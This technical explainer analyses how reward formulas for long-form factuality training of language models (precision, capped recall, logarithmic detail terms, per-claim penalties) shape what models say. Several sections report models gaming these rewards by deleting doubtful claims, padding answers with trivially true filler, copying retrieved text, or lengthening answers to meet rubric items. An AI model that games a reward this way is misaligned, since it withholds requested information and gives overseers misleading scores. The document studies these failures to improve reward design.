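# Combining factual precision and informativeness in one reward: weighted sums, products and precision floors

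## The two quantities and the single number that training needs

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question with several confident paragraphs that mix true statements with false ones, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to reduce hallucinations is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. But if the reward is the share of statements that are true, a model can raise it by saying very little. For example, a model asked for the history of Paris could reply only that "Paris is in France", which is accurate but nearly useless.

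Designers of such rewards therefore try to measure two things. Factual precision is the share of an answer's statements that pass a check against evidence. Informativeness is how much of the requested information the answer supplies. The usual training algorithms accept only one number per answer, so designers have to combine both quantities in one formula. The choice matters because some formulas push a model to say less, some to guess, and some to pad its answers.

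### Scoring a long answer

A long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed judging "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They asked three commercial systems for short biographies, split each biography into atomic facts (26 to 41 on average, depending on the system), and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. A single checkable statement extracted from an answer is generally called a claim.

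*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) turned this into a procedure for many kinds of answers. First, a language model extracts the claims that evidence could in principle settle, skipping advice, opinion and fiction. A program then enters each claim into Google Search and collects up to ten results. Finally, a language model called the verifier labels the claim supported if the results back it and unsupported otherwise.

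The verdicts give four numbers. S is the number of supported claims, U the number of unsupported ones, T = S + U the total, and P = S/T the factual precision. Take a short biography of an invented person:

> Marta Vellin (1871–1940) was a Danish botanist from Aarhus. She studied in Leiden, catalogued the mosses of Jutland and published a field guide in 1909.

| Claim | What the search turns up | Verdict |
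|---|---|---|
| Vellin was Danish | agreement | supported |
| Vellin was a botanist | agreement | supported |
| She came from Aarhus | agreement | supported |
| Her birth year was 1871 | agreement | supported |
| She died in 1940 | agreement | supported |
| She studied in Leiden | a page that places her studies in Copenhagen | unsupported |
| She catalogued the mosses of Jutland | agreement | supported |
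| She published a field guide in 1909 | nothing either way | unsupported |

So S = 6, U = 2, T = 8 and P = 0.75.

The precision of 0.75 depends on how finely the extractor divides the text into claims. A coarser extractor might treat "a Danish botanist from Aarhus" as one claim and the two dates as another. The same text would then have five claims, three of them supported, and a precision of 0.60. Extractors can also divide text too finely. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier pipeline, split a remark about one museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that the museum is a place.

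"Unsupported" is also a much wider category than "false". When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers, the search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for about 42%. Some designers count only contradictions against an answer, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), and by that standard about 97% of the same claims would pass. The gap comes entirely from the rule for inconclusive evidence, before anyone has chosen a reward formula.

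A count of claims also doesn't reflect their importance. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every fact has equal weight, so Vellin's profession counts for as much as the date of her field guide. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that the standard metrics credit a supported claim whether or not it bears on the question. They retrained five published methods on a common model and found that the choice of evidence source or verifier changed the scores more than any of the methods did. P is best read as the result of a particular measurement procedure, and a model in training will adapt to that procedure.

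### Why training needs one number

Most of this work uses group-relative reinforcement learning, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average, called the baseline, and less likely if it is below. If four answers receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and their advantages (reward minus average) are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The original version also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but some variants do not.

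Suppose the group contains both the Vellin biography and the single sentence "Marta Vellin was a Danish botanist." The sentence has P = 1 and S = 2, and the biography has P = 0.75 and S = 6. Each is better on one measure, so we can't tell which is above the average until we convert each pair into a single number, which is called scalarization. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a scalarization function as one that maps a value with several components to a scalar.

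The two measures need not conflict across different systems. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, the search-assisted PerplexityAI stated the most facts (about 41) and had the highest precision (71.5%), while InstructGPT stated the fewest (about 26) and had the lowest precision (42.5%). Better access to information improves both measures. The conflict arises within a single model whose knowledge is roughly fixed. If the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to which claims are true, it can raise its precision by dropping the claims it is less sure of.

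Combining several aims into one reward is common well beyond language models. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, criticise the usual routine, in which an engineer picks rewards and penalties, trains the system, looks at its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until the result is acceptable. They call this semi-blind because the engineer sees only the few combinations that were tried. They also object that it lets engineers make a decision that belongs to the people affected. That objection has some force here, because how many false statements a reader should accept to get one more true one depends on the reader, and presumably differs between a pub quiz and a question about drug doses.

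*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises the further objection that some preferences cannot be expressed as a scalar at all. The example is a lexicographic ordering, which always ranks the more precise answer higher and uses detail only to break ties. This problem seems less serious for answers of limited length. Precision can then take only finitely many values, so a large enough weight on it would reproduce the ordering, though people might not want the resulting model.

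The order of combining and averaging also matters. A designer can average precision and detail over many answers and then combine the averages, or combine the two within each answer and then average the results. Group-relative training does the second, so a rule in the reward such as "at least 90% precision" applies to each answer separately. This is stricter than requiring 90% on average.

### Stand-ins for informativeness

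Unlike precision, informativeness cannot be estimated directly, because nobody has a complete list of what a good answer to an open question contains. Rewards therefore include a substitute for it in a part of the formula called the detail term, and five such substitutes are in use.

- **Supported count.** The simplest is S itself, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call the detail level of an answer.
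- **Logarithm of the count.** The reward that the same researchers built at Meta uses log(1 + S), so that each further supported claim adds less than the one before.
- **Capped ratio.** Song and colleagues measure recall as the smaller of 1 and S/K, where the target count K is the number of supported claims at which recall is treated as complete.
- **Checklist coverage.** A program compares the answer with a list of points prepared for that particular question and reports the share that the answer covers.
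- **Comparison with a reference.** A language model acting as judge reads the answer beside a reference answer, and the term is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise.

The first three are functions of S, so a central fact raises them no more than a trivial one. They differ in how fast the credit for another supported claim falls as S grows. For Vellin's biography, S is 6 and log(1 + S), using natural logarithms, is about 1.95. Doubling the supported claims to 12 raises the logarithm only to about 2.56. The capped ratio gives no credit for supported claims beyond K.

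K is a matter of convention. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of question, to the median number of claims that a collection of models produced. Amatya and colleagues use 20 for biographies, while FactAlign, one of the methods they reproduced, uses 100. Vellin's six supported claims earn a recall of 0.30 when K is 20 and 0.06 when K is 100. Chen and colleagues consider the constant semi-arbitrary and prefer to report S. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) still use the capped ratio in *Only Say What You Know*, where they call it "helpfulness", although it is based only on a count.

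Checklists come closer to the question the reader asked, but much depends on who writes them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two commercial language models list the required and optional points of a rich answer and a third model merge the lists. Required points supply up to 0.8 of the coverage score, and optional points supply the last 0.2 only once the answer has covered every required one. This score measures how much of what the question demands appears in the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample eight answers from the model before training, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, after removing duplicates and minor items. Coverage of this list measures how much of what the model could already state correctly appears in its answer, so a topic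 on which it could state little gets a short list that is easy to cover.

The judge's comparison is the only one of the five that covers the whole answer, including its relevance. But, as Wang and colleagues note, a preference alone does not identify the missing content.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

Training can collapse toward vagueness, where the model makes few, safe or empty claims, or toward verbosity, where it makes many claims. Wang and colleagues moved the same starting model, Qwen3-4B, in both directions by changing only the reward. Before training, the model wrote 16.0 factual sentences per answer, and 21.4% of its answers contained no unsupported sentence. After training with a reward based only on whether every sentence had support, it wrote 11.7 sentences per answer and 41.2% of its answers were fully supported, but its checklist coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334.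 After training on checklist coverage alone, it wrote 36.0 sentences per answer and only 9.7% of its answers were fully supported.

Part of this is arithmetic, since a shorter answer has fewer chances to go wrong. Under the crude assumption that every sentence has the same independent chance of being supported, the untrained model's figures imply a chance of about 91% per sentence. Shortening the answer to 11.7 sentences would alone raise the share of answers with every sentence supported to about 32%, roughly half of the improvement. Lengthening it to 36 sentences would lower the share to about 3%, below the 9.7% that the researchers measured after coverage-only training. The measured drop therefore doesn't show that the model's individual sentences became less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

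Those extra sentences could have come from guessing or from filler. A model guesses when it states things it has little reason to believe, in the hope that some prove right. Filler claims are true but do not help answer the question. If the model adds four guesses about Vellin's prizes and family to her biography, and one happens to be correct, the counts become S = 7 and T = 12, so precision drops from 0.75 to 0.58. If it instead adds that Aarhus is in Denmark, that Leiden is in the Netherlands, that Jutland is a peninsula and that mosses are plants, T is again 12, but S is now 10 and precision rises to 0.83. A formula that gives generous credit for supported claims and a light penalty for unsupported ones rewards guessing. A heavier penalty removes that reward but does not discourage filler, because filler raises both S and precision.

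### The families of formula

R is the capped ratio, the smaller of 1 and S/K. The main ways to combine it with precision are listed below. The weights and the 0.9 are only examples.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 × P + 0.5 × R |
| Product | P × R |
| Harmonic mean | 2PR / (P + R), the F1@K score of Song and colleagues |
| Precision floor | R if P is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 |
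| All-true reward | 1 if U = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Constraint | the highest average R for which average P stays at or above 0.9 |

A project's stated aim and its reward can take different forms. Li and colleagues describe their goal as a constraint, to cover as many well-established facts as possible without going beyond what the model knows, but they train on a weighted sum.

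## Precision alone, and a test for any reward formula

The simplest reward for truthfulness is factual precision alone, P = S/T. Most of the combined formulas contain it, and a short calculation shows what a model trained on it learns to leave out. The same calculation works for the other formulas.

### The lowest probability at which a claim pays

Suppose a model can add one more claim to an answer, and the claim is true with probability p. The inclusion threshold of a reward is the lowest p at which adding the claim raises the expected reward. A model trained on a reward with a threshold near 1 learns to state only what is practically certain, and it learns to state anything that might be true if the threshold is near 0.

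For plain precision the threshold is easy to derive. If the answer has T claims, of which S are true on average, the extra claim changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). The change is

(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (p − P)/(T + 1)

so the claim pays only if p is greater than P. In the Vellin biography, where P is 0.75 and T is 8, a further claim with a 90% chance of being true would raise expected precision to about 0.77, and one with a 60% chance would lower it to about 0.73.

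The threshold therefore depends on the rest of the answer. A claim that is 80% likely to be true lowers the score of an answer with a precision of 0.95, but raises the score of one with a precision of 0.40. The reward thus discourages some claims on subjects where the model is usually accurate, but encourages equally likely claims on subjects where it is often wrong, which probably no reader would want.

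### Deleting and diluting

Removing a claim with p below P raises the expected score by (P − p)/(T − 1). It also raises P, the threshold for removal, so the next-weakest claim may now be worth removing too. This can continue until all remaining claims are equally likely to be true, which may leave only one.

The model can also keep its doubtful claims and dilute them with near-certain ones, like the filler about Aarhus and mosses. Twelve such additions would raise the Vellin biography's precision to 0.90 without removing either unsupported claim.

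Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, measured how much trivial or repeated statements can raise a precision score. Starting from a few handwritten examples, they trained models to write biographies made of trivially true statements, or of one easy fact in many paraphrases. Normal biographies from Mistral-7B had a FActScore precision of 54%, compared with 83% for the trivial ones and 78% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82% with trivial statements. The researchers also falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and appended sentences from the trained models. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

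Copying has the same effect when a model answers from documents that a search has supplied. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences that the documents support. They write it as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences the model copied, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of those it wrote itself. In one collection of answers, human checkers found 1.9% of the copied sentences unsupported, against 12.2% of the others. At those rates an answer with no copying would score about 0.88 and a fully copied one about 0.98, although the model's own sentences would be no more reliable than before.

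### A pool of 40 claims

To compare the formulas on the same example, suppose the model has 40 candidate claims for a question, ten each with probability 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 of being true. It states them in order from most to least likely and can stop anywhere. The last column gives a variant of precision explained below.

| Claims stated | Expected supported claims | Plain precision, S/T | Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) |
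|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.950 | 0.864 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.850 | 0.810 |
| 30 | 22 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 40 | 24.5 | 0.613 | 0.598 |

Plain precision gives one first-tier claim the same score as all ten, so it doesn't favour finishing the tier. An eleventh claim, at 0.75, lowers the average to 0.93, so plain precision never favours going past the first tier either. A reader who would have welcomed the 7.5 true claims in the second tier gets none of them, and may get only a single sentence.

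Amatya and colleagues saw this style of answer when they tested FAITH, a method designed around short factual questions, on biographies. The FAITH-trained model gave very brief answers, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It still had the highest precision of the six models compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, which gave 12 supported claims per biography. FAITH's reward is not precision, so this result is evidence about precision as a measure and doesn't show the effect of training on it.

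Precision also needs a rule for answers with no claims, where S/T is 0/0. Amatya and colleagues score such answers as zero. On a second set of questions, where FAITH's answers often contained no claims, its precision was 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when they left the empty answers out. The choice matters even more in a reward, because if empty answers scored high enough, a model could maximize its reward by making no claims.

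### Smoothed precision

Adding a constant to the denominator avoids the division by zero. Chen and colleagues use S/(T + 1), which is the plain precision of an answer that contains one extra unsupported claim the model cannot delete. A new claim raises this score if (S + p)/(T + 2) is greater than S/(T + 1), which simplifies to

p > S/(T + 1)

The threshold for adding a claim is the current smoothed score. It is lower than the threshold under plain precision, especially for very short answers. After one claim at 0.95, the threshold is 0.475, so the model gains by continuing through the first tier of the pool. After ten such claims, the threshold is 0.864, above the next tier's 0.75, so the model scores highest if it stops there.

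The stopping point depends on how many sure claims the model has. If it had only three claims at 0.95, the smoothed score after them would be 2.85/4, or about 0.71, and adding each of the ten claims at 0.75 would raise it. Plain precision would still favour stopping at three or fewer. Smoothing therefore helps most on subjects where the model is sure of few claims.

As Amatya and colleagues point out, smoothed precision equals P × T/(T + 1), so at any fixed precision P above zero it rises with the number of claims T. But the increase is small once an answer has reached ordinary length. At P = 0.7, going from 20 claims to 40 raises the score from 0.667 to 0.683, a gain of about 0.016. Turning one unsupported claim into a supported one in the 20-claim answer would add 0.048, about three times as much. Doubling the length raises the score only if overall precision stays above about 0.683, which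 allows a drop of less than two percentage points.

A larger constant would strengthen the incentive to add claims. If the reward is S/(T + d), the threshold for adding a claim is also S/(T + d). In the pool, d must exceed about 2.7 before the claims at 0.75 raise the reward, and 14 before the claims at 0.50 do. Li and colleagues include such a constant in their initial objective, but only to avoid division by zero. Their working reward instead gives zero to an answer without claims.

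### Whether training on precision shortened answers

Given the threshold, training on precision should remove doubtful claims, but it may not shorten whole answers. The early evidence on length is mixed and comes mostly from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) reports that DPO on pairs ranked by factuality score reduced errors in 7-billion-parameter Llama models, while the number of correct facts often rose and never fell more than slightly.

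Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of responses ranked by the percentage of correct facts. The changes below are relative to the model before DPO.

| Test questions | Average length | Correct facts | Erroneous facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −5% | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Alpaca Fact (general factual requests) | +23% | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 |
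| FAVA (knowledge-intensive requests) | +21% | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 |

The answers got shorter only on biographies, but the total number of facts fell on all three sets, by 9%, 20% and 24%. The model used more text per checkable fact, so a word count would have hidden the loss. Most of the missing facts were errors, as the threshold predicts for a model that can distinguish its correct claims from its errors fairly well. Lin and colleagues also trained the model on pairs ranked by how well each answer followed the instructions, and this version wrote longer answers than the precision-trained one on every set. Factuality training may be known for producing short answers partly because it is compared with this more usual kind of training.

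FActScore originally penalized answers with fewer than ten facts. Lin and colleagues left this penalty out of their evaluation because they assumed that their separate test of instruction-following would catch answers with too little detail.

Later designers limited length differences in the training data. Chen and colleagues observed that more factual answers tend to be shorter, because they lack the false statements, and that DPO can therefore teach a model simply to write less. They used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* applies a similar limit to the DPO runs it uses for comparison. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that without such a limit, training for precision can reduce the number of supported claims. Before DPO, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each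 question, with no control on length. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Length-matched DPO then raised the count to 25.7 and precision to 67.8%. The first stage also taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so the choice of precise answers may not explain the whole drop.

In the clearest case of shortening, a recent one, Pham and colleagues applied group-relative training to Qwen3.5-9B with the share of supported sentences as the only reward. On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73%, which shows that the model was both deleting and diluting. Its score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so much of what disappeared was information the questions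 had asked for.

The collapse was much milder when Pham and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Answers averaged 60 words, although the model declined 14.7% of the questions, up from 6.1%. With the same penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's answers barely shortened across five test sets, from 50 words to 49. How much answers shorten evidently depends on the model and on how much training lets it change, as well as on the reward formula. Li and colleagues report that their comparison runs with FActScore as the reward consistently raised precision but lowered recall.

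### What the test assumes

The calculation above treats each claim as having a fixed probability of being true, whatever else the answer contains. That assumption fails when stating one claim changes the probability of the next. Li and colleagues note that early errors can snowball in long answers. If a biography starts with the wrong birthplace, the school and the first employer may well be wrong too, so a doubtful early claim lowers the expected reward by more than its own p suggests. If the probabilities are fixed, it does not matter for plain and smoothed precision whether claims tend to be true or false together, because the expected number of true claims is the sum of their probabilities. It does matter for an all-true reward.

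Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men called Dick Hanley, one in American football and the other in swimming. Wikipedia supports each fact on its own, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the facts aren't all true of the same person.

The test also assumes a perfect verifier. Errors spread evenly across claims shrink the differences in reward but keep the claims in the same order. If the verifier accepts true claims at rate a and false ones at a lower rate b, a claim that is true with probability p passes with probability b + (a − b)p. This increases with p, so a claim still raises plain precision exactly when it is more likely to be true than the average of the others.

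Uneven errors are more serious because they can reverse the ranking of claims. Suppose the verifier never accepts a false claim, accepts every true claim about a famous event, but finds support for only 60% of the true claims about an obscure one. A claim about the obscure event with p = 0.95 then passes 57% of the time, while a claim about the famous event with p = 0.75 passes 75% of the time. Training would favour the claim about the famous event, although the model is surer of the other.

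Amatya and colleagues found errors that could have this effect. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the automatic verifier was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Passages from the subject's Wikipedia article also supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search had supported.

Using averages is another simplification. An answer with one claim that has a 95% chance of being true has the same expected precision as an answer with ten such claims, but the first scores either 0 or 1, while the second usually scores 0.9 or 1. This matters when a designer keeps only the best of several samples, because short answers have more extreme scores. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is perfect is 84% when they have five claims each and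 below 1% when they have twenty. Choosing the most precise answer as a model to imitate therefore favours short ones, even when their claims are no more reliable. For formulas that are not linear in S, such as a logarithm or a cap, the average reward also differs from the reward calculated from the average S.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the model can estimate its own p and act on that estimate. Some evidence supports this. Lin and colleagues describe a model, trained for both factuality and instruction-following, that wrote a fairly short biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew and a detailed, mostly correct one of the better-known Ji Sung. But *Factuality on Demand* (2026) reports that frontier models do not reliably reach a requested level of factuality through prompting alone, which suggests that they estimate the accuracy of their claims poorly or don't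 act on their estimates.

If the model could not tell which of its claims were more likely to be true, each claim in the pool would have the same chance of being true, 24.5/40 or about 0.61. Deleting claims would no longer raise expected precision, so plain precision would not favour any particular length. Smoothed precision would favour stating all 40, because its threshold would always stay below 0.61. The same formula can therefore lead one model to stop at ten claims and another to state every claim it can produce. Training results also differ. The number of supported claims rose in Chen and colleagues' run on smoothed precision alone, but fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography in a shorter run by Amatya and colleagues, which left out the relevance term. The shorter run had only a tenth of the published training and its reward stayed flat, so it is weak evidence about the effect of longer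 training.

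## Weighted sums of precision and detail

A reward for precision alone gives a model no reason to state a claim that it is less sure of than the average of the rest. The simplest remedy is to add some credit for detail. A designer can add the number of supported claims, or its logarithm, to the precision score. Another option is to drop precision and award a point for each supported claim, with a penalty for each unsupported one. These sums set very different thresholds for including a claim. The threshold depends on how precise the rest of the answer is when the reward uses the logarithm or the plain count. It also falls as the answer gets longer under the plain count. The threshold under the points scheme is a constant that the designer chooses.

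### Adding the logarithm of the count

Take the reward

P + λ·log(1 + S)

where λ is a weight. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.69 × λ. That is worth as much as 0.7 percentage points of precision when λ is 0.01, 7 points when λ is 0.1, and 69 points when λ is 1.

A further claim with probability p changes the expected precision by (p − P)/(T + 1), as before. If the verifier supports it, the claim also raises the logarithm by about 1/(S + 1), which comes to p/(S + 1) on average. So the claim pays if

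(p − P)/(T + 1) + λp/(S + 1) > 0

Unless the answer is very short, S + 1 is close to P × (T + 1). The factor T + 1 then cancels, which leaves

p > P²/(P + λ)

| Precision of the rest of the answer | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

As an answer grows, the penalty for an error and the credit for a correct claim shrink at the same rate, so the threshold does not depend on the answer's length. The threshold is always below P, so adding a claim that is as reliable as the rest always raises the expected reward. Plain precision gives one sure claim and ten sure claims the same score, but adding even a tiny logarithmic term makes the ten score higher.

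Plain precision also treats equally likely claims differently on different subjects, and the logarithm doesn't fix this. With λ at 0.1, a claim needs a probability of 0.86 on a subject where 95% of the model's claims are right, but only 0.32 on one where 40% are. If anything, the logarithm makes the disparity slightly worse, because it lowers the required probability by about a tenth on the first subject and by a fifth on the second.

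### Adding the count itself

If the reward is P + λS, the credit for another supported claim stays at λ however many the answer already has. The threshold becomes approximately

p > P/(1 + λT)

At a precision of 0.7 and a λ of 0.01, this threshold is 0.64 for an answer with 10 claims, 0.47 for one with 50 and 0.35 for one with 100. Each added claim lowers the threshold for the next, because an error reduces precision less in a longer answer, while a correct claim still adds the same amount to the detail term. The added guesses also reduce P, which lowers the threshold further. A model may therefore keep adding claims until it runs out of things to say or reaches a length limit. The plain average of precision and capped recall behaves the same way until S reaches the target count.

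*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on rewards that add up credit item by item. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, some requiring something to be present and others requiring something to be absent. Over one training run, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they met more of the presence criteria. Across 500 prompts at eight stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria, but length had essentially no relationship with how many absence criteria they met. The paper treats these as correlations and doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

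### Points per claim

The third sum is

S − c·U

where c is the penalty for an unsupported claim. A further claim gains p on average and loses c(1 − p), so it pays if

p > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 0.50 when c is 1, 0.67 when c is 2, 0.75 when c is 3 and 0.90 when c is 9. It does not depend on the rest of the answer. If all of the model's claims on a subject fall below the threshold, the best answer contains no claims.

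Some exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same for tests of language models. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. This is the rule above with c = t/(1 − t). (The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives a penalty of 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67.) The proposal is for single questions, and in a long answer the equivalent of "I don't know" is leaving a claim out.

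The same paper finds that most popular benchmarks neither credit abstentions nor penalize errors, which corresponds to a c of zero and makes any guess worthwhile. It also argues that test instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise only a model that is always right could be best at every level of caution. A reward with a fixed c has this limitation, because it trains the model to be equally cautious for all readers.

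The choice of c can determine which of two very different answers scores higher. With c at 2, the Marta Vellin biography (six supported claims, two unsupported) and the single sentence about her (two supported claims) both score 2 points. The biography scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and the sentence scores higher if it is larger.

Dividing the points by the number of claims, to put long and short answers on one scale, would undo the scheme. The result, (S − cU)/T, equals (1 + c)P − c, which is precision on a different scale, so the threshold goes back to P.

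A fixed threshold is also more sensitive to verifier errors than plain precision is. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. With c at 2, a claim needs a 67% chance of passing to be worth including, so it must be at least about 82% likely to be true. With c at 9, it would need a 90% chance, but even a claim that is certain to be true has only an 80% chance, so the model would do best to say nothing. Verifiers often reject true claims about obscure subjects, so a penalty that seems reasonable could lead a model to say nothing about them.

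### The pool under the three sums

The pool of 40 candidate claims, ten each at probabilities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, shows where a model would stop adding claims under each sum. The first three score columns use smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), and the expected number of supported claims. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Claims stated | Logarithm, λ = 0.2 | Logarithm, λ = 1 | Count, λ = 0.015 | Points, c = 2 |
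|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.334 | 3.215 | 1.006 | 8.5 |
| 20 | **1.388** | 3.700 | **1.065** | **11.0** |
| 30 | 1.337 | **3.845** | 1.040 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 1.245 | 3.836 | 0.965 | −6.5 |

In three of the four columns, the score is highest at 20 claims, of which 17 should be true. With the logarithm and a λ of 1, it is highest at 30 claims, including ten that are no more likely to be true than false. With a λ of 1.1, it would be highest at all 40. With a λ of 0.1, the scores for 10 and 20 claims are almost equal, and with 0.01 the score would be highest at 10, as it is for smoothed precision alone.

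Now suppose the subject is richer and the model has twice as many candidate claims at each confidence level. With a weight of 0.2 on the logarithm, or with points at c = 2, it should still stop after the claims at 0.75. With a weight of 0.015 on the count, it should continue through the claims at 0.50 and state 60, of which about 16 would be false, even though it is no surer of any claim than before. A weight on the plain count that works for short biographies can therefore be far too high for richer subjects.

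### The Meta experiments

The most detailed training tests of such a sum come from Chen and colleagues, who presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·W

W represents relevance. It is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. With the weight μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

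The original model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the judge during training. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 factual questions, 3,000 for the imitation stage and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each question. Checking one answer with the standard VERISCORE program took about two minutes, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. For the final evaluation, they used the standard program with GPT-4o as the judge, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect quirks of the training setup. The figures below are averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is against the original model.

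| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
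| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' general formula includes a logarithmic detail term, but they trained the model they present as their main result with λ at 0, which leaves only precision and relevance. The detail term therefore did not contribute to that model's gains of 23 points in precision and 23% in supported claims. Luo and colleagues, who train on the same sum as a baseline, say its detail and relevance terms protect against overly short answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, the number of supported claims rose even without either term.

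That result also seems to conflict with the introduction to Chen and colleagues' paper, where they warn that a reward for factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed. They don't explain why this didn't happen here. A likely reason, inferred from their figures, is that reinforcement learning started from a model that was leaving out facts it could have supplied. The imitation stage had cut its supported claims to 17.5 per answer, at a precision of 55.9%. At that precision, adding a claim with roughly a better than even chance of being correct raises the reward on average, so the model could gain by restoring facts it had learned to leave out.

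The main model's results on individual question sets fit this account. On LongFact, the original model gave 36.8 supported claims, the imitation stage cut this to 26.2, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 37.2. On FAVA, the corresponding counts were 30.7, 18.5 and 30.8. The account can't be complete, though, because on the hardest set the final count was 20.2, well above the original 7.8.

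Filler probably contributed too, since Chen and colleagues took the 43.5% win rate as a sign that some of the new facts were less relevant to the questions. Reasoning before answering may also have helped, and smoothing slightly favors longer answers.

Other starting points and rewards gave different results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B only for answers in which every sentence had support, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps. They then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the Meta gains in their much shorter training run.

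The row that adds the logarithm to precision alone is the most surprising. Supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3, and precision rose from 69.7% to 74.5%. The threshold calculation predicts almost no change, since a λ of 0.01 lowers the threshold only from 0.70 to 0.69, and a lower threshold should, if anything, reduce precision.

Filler explains this puzzling result. Compared with the precision-only model, this model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. A model with about 70% precision is unlikely to add eight claims that are nearly all true unless they are easy to get right. Chen and colleagues found general statements in the answers that were correct but less relevant to the question. The win rate had also fallen to 36.9%.

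It is less clear that the logarithm caused this. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the logarithm, while the gain in precision adds about 0.05. So most of the reward for filler came from the precision term, which the other run also had. The logarithm's small but steady push toward longer answers may have led the model to start padding sooner. The difference might also be partly chance, since the table gives one result per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

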